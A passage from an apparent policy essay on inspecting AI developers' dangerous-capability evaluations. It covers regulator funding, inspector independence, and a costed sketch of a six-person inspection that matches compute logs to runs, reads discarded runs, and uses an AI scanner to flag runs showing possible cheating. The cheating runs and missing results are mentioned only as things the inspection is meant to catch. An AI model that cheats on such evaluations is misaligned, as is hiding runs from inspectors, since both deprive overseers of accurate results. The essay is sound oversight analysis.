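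Drug companies also help pay for their regulator, through user fees, but a company can't pick its inspector or dismiss one who finds too much. AI developers could likewise pay a fixed levy into a common fund, and a public body could assign the inspectors. The levy should be set by law, because the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay its fees, which the AI Now Institute believes gives them leverage. Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but put them under an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation.

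Personal ties, like money, can threaten evaluators' independence. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards both warn that evaluators embedded at a company will come to see its employees as friends. Inspectors who visit for a month and go to a different developer next time should be less exposed to this, but they will also know the company less well.

### A sketch of an inspection

Suppose a regulator uses its legal power to inspect the dangerous-capability results in Alder's latest system card. The card reports ten evaluations of 200 runs each, or 2,000 runs in total. The regulator sends six people, the same number as METR has at Anthropic: a lead inspector, two engineers who have run such evaluations, a computing infrastructure specialist, a statistician, and an expert in hacking or biology.

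| Stage | Working days | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 10 | Orders Alder to preserve its records, reads the test plans and obtains any outside time stamps |
| Matching | 5 | Copies the logs, matches every job in the compute log to a run, and interviews the engineers without their managers |
| Reading | 10 | Reads suspicious, discarded and randomly chosen runs |
| Repeating | 5 | Reruns the two evaluations whose scores came closest to a safety threshold, 400 runs in all |
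| Report | 10 | Writes up the findings and considers Alder's reply |

The team spends the middle 20 days at Alder's offices. It does the matching early because that determines which runs there are to read. Suppose the matching turns up 200 discarded runs. The inspectors need 50 hours to spend 15 minutes on each, mainly checking Alder's reason for discarding it. An AI scanner flags 58 of the reported runs as possible cheating, as in the earlier example, and the inspectors spend an hour on each, or 58 hours in total.

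The inspectors also read 300 randomly chosen runs that the scanner did not flag. If they find no cheating in these, they can be 95 percent confident that the scanner missed it in fewer than 1 percent of the unflagged runs. All the reading takes about 408 hours, and six people working eight hours a day for ten days have 480 hours.

The cost depends mostly on pay. The estimate below assumes that an inspector works 220 days a year and costs $500,000 a year, including overheads. This is far more than a typical civil servant costs, because the regulator would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

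| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Six people for 40 days | $545,000 |
| Travel | Six people for 20 days at $400 a day | $48,000 |
| Computing | 400 repeated runs of 2 million tokens, plus three AI scanners reading 2,200 transcripts of 20,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens | $9,000 |
| Secure equipment and legal advice | A lump sum | $100,000 |
| Alder's own staff | 60 working days at the inspectors' rate | $136,000 |
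| Total | | About $840,000 |

The total would fall to about $500,000 if staff cost half as much, and rise to about $2.6 million if the regulator sent twice as many people for twice as long. The team could repeat all ten evaluations for another $32,000 in computing.

Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right if the task is to follow everything the company does. This inspection covers a single document and would leave out Alder's training, its security and most of its internal use of the model. It would probably find the 60 missing runs if they were in the compute log, but it would not show what score a more determined tester could have got from the model.

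One such inspection a year at each of 30 developers would cost about $25 million and occupy about 33 full-time inspectors, a third of the number the FDA has for research inspections. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, or at least $400 million a year between them.

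The pace of releases is harder to accommodate. If each developer released four major models a year, the regulator would need about 130 inspectors and $100 million to inspect every release. It could instead inspect every release from the few most advanced developers and visit the others once a year, but it would have to decide which developers count as the most advanced.
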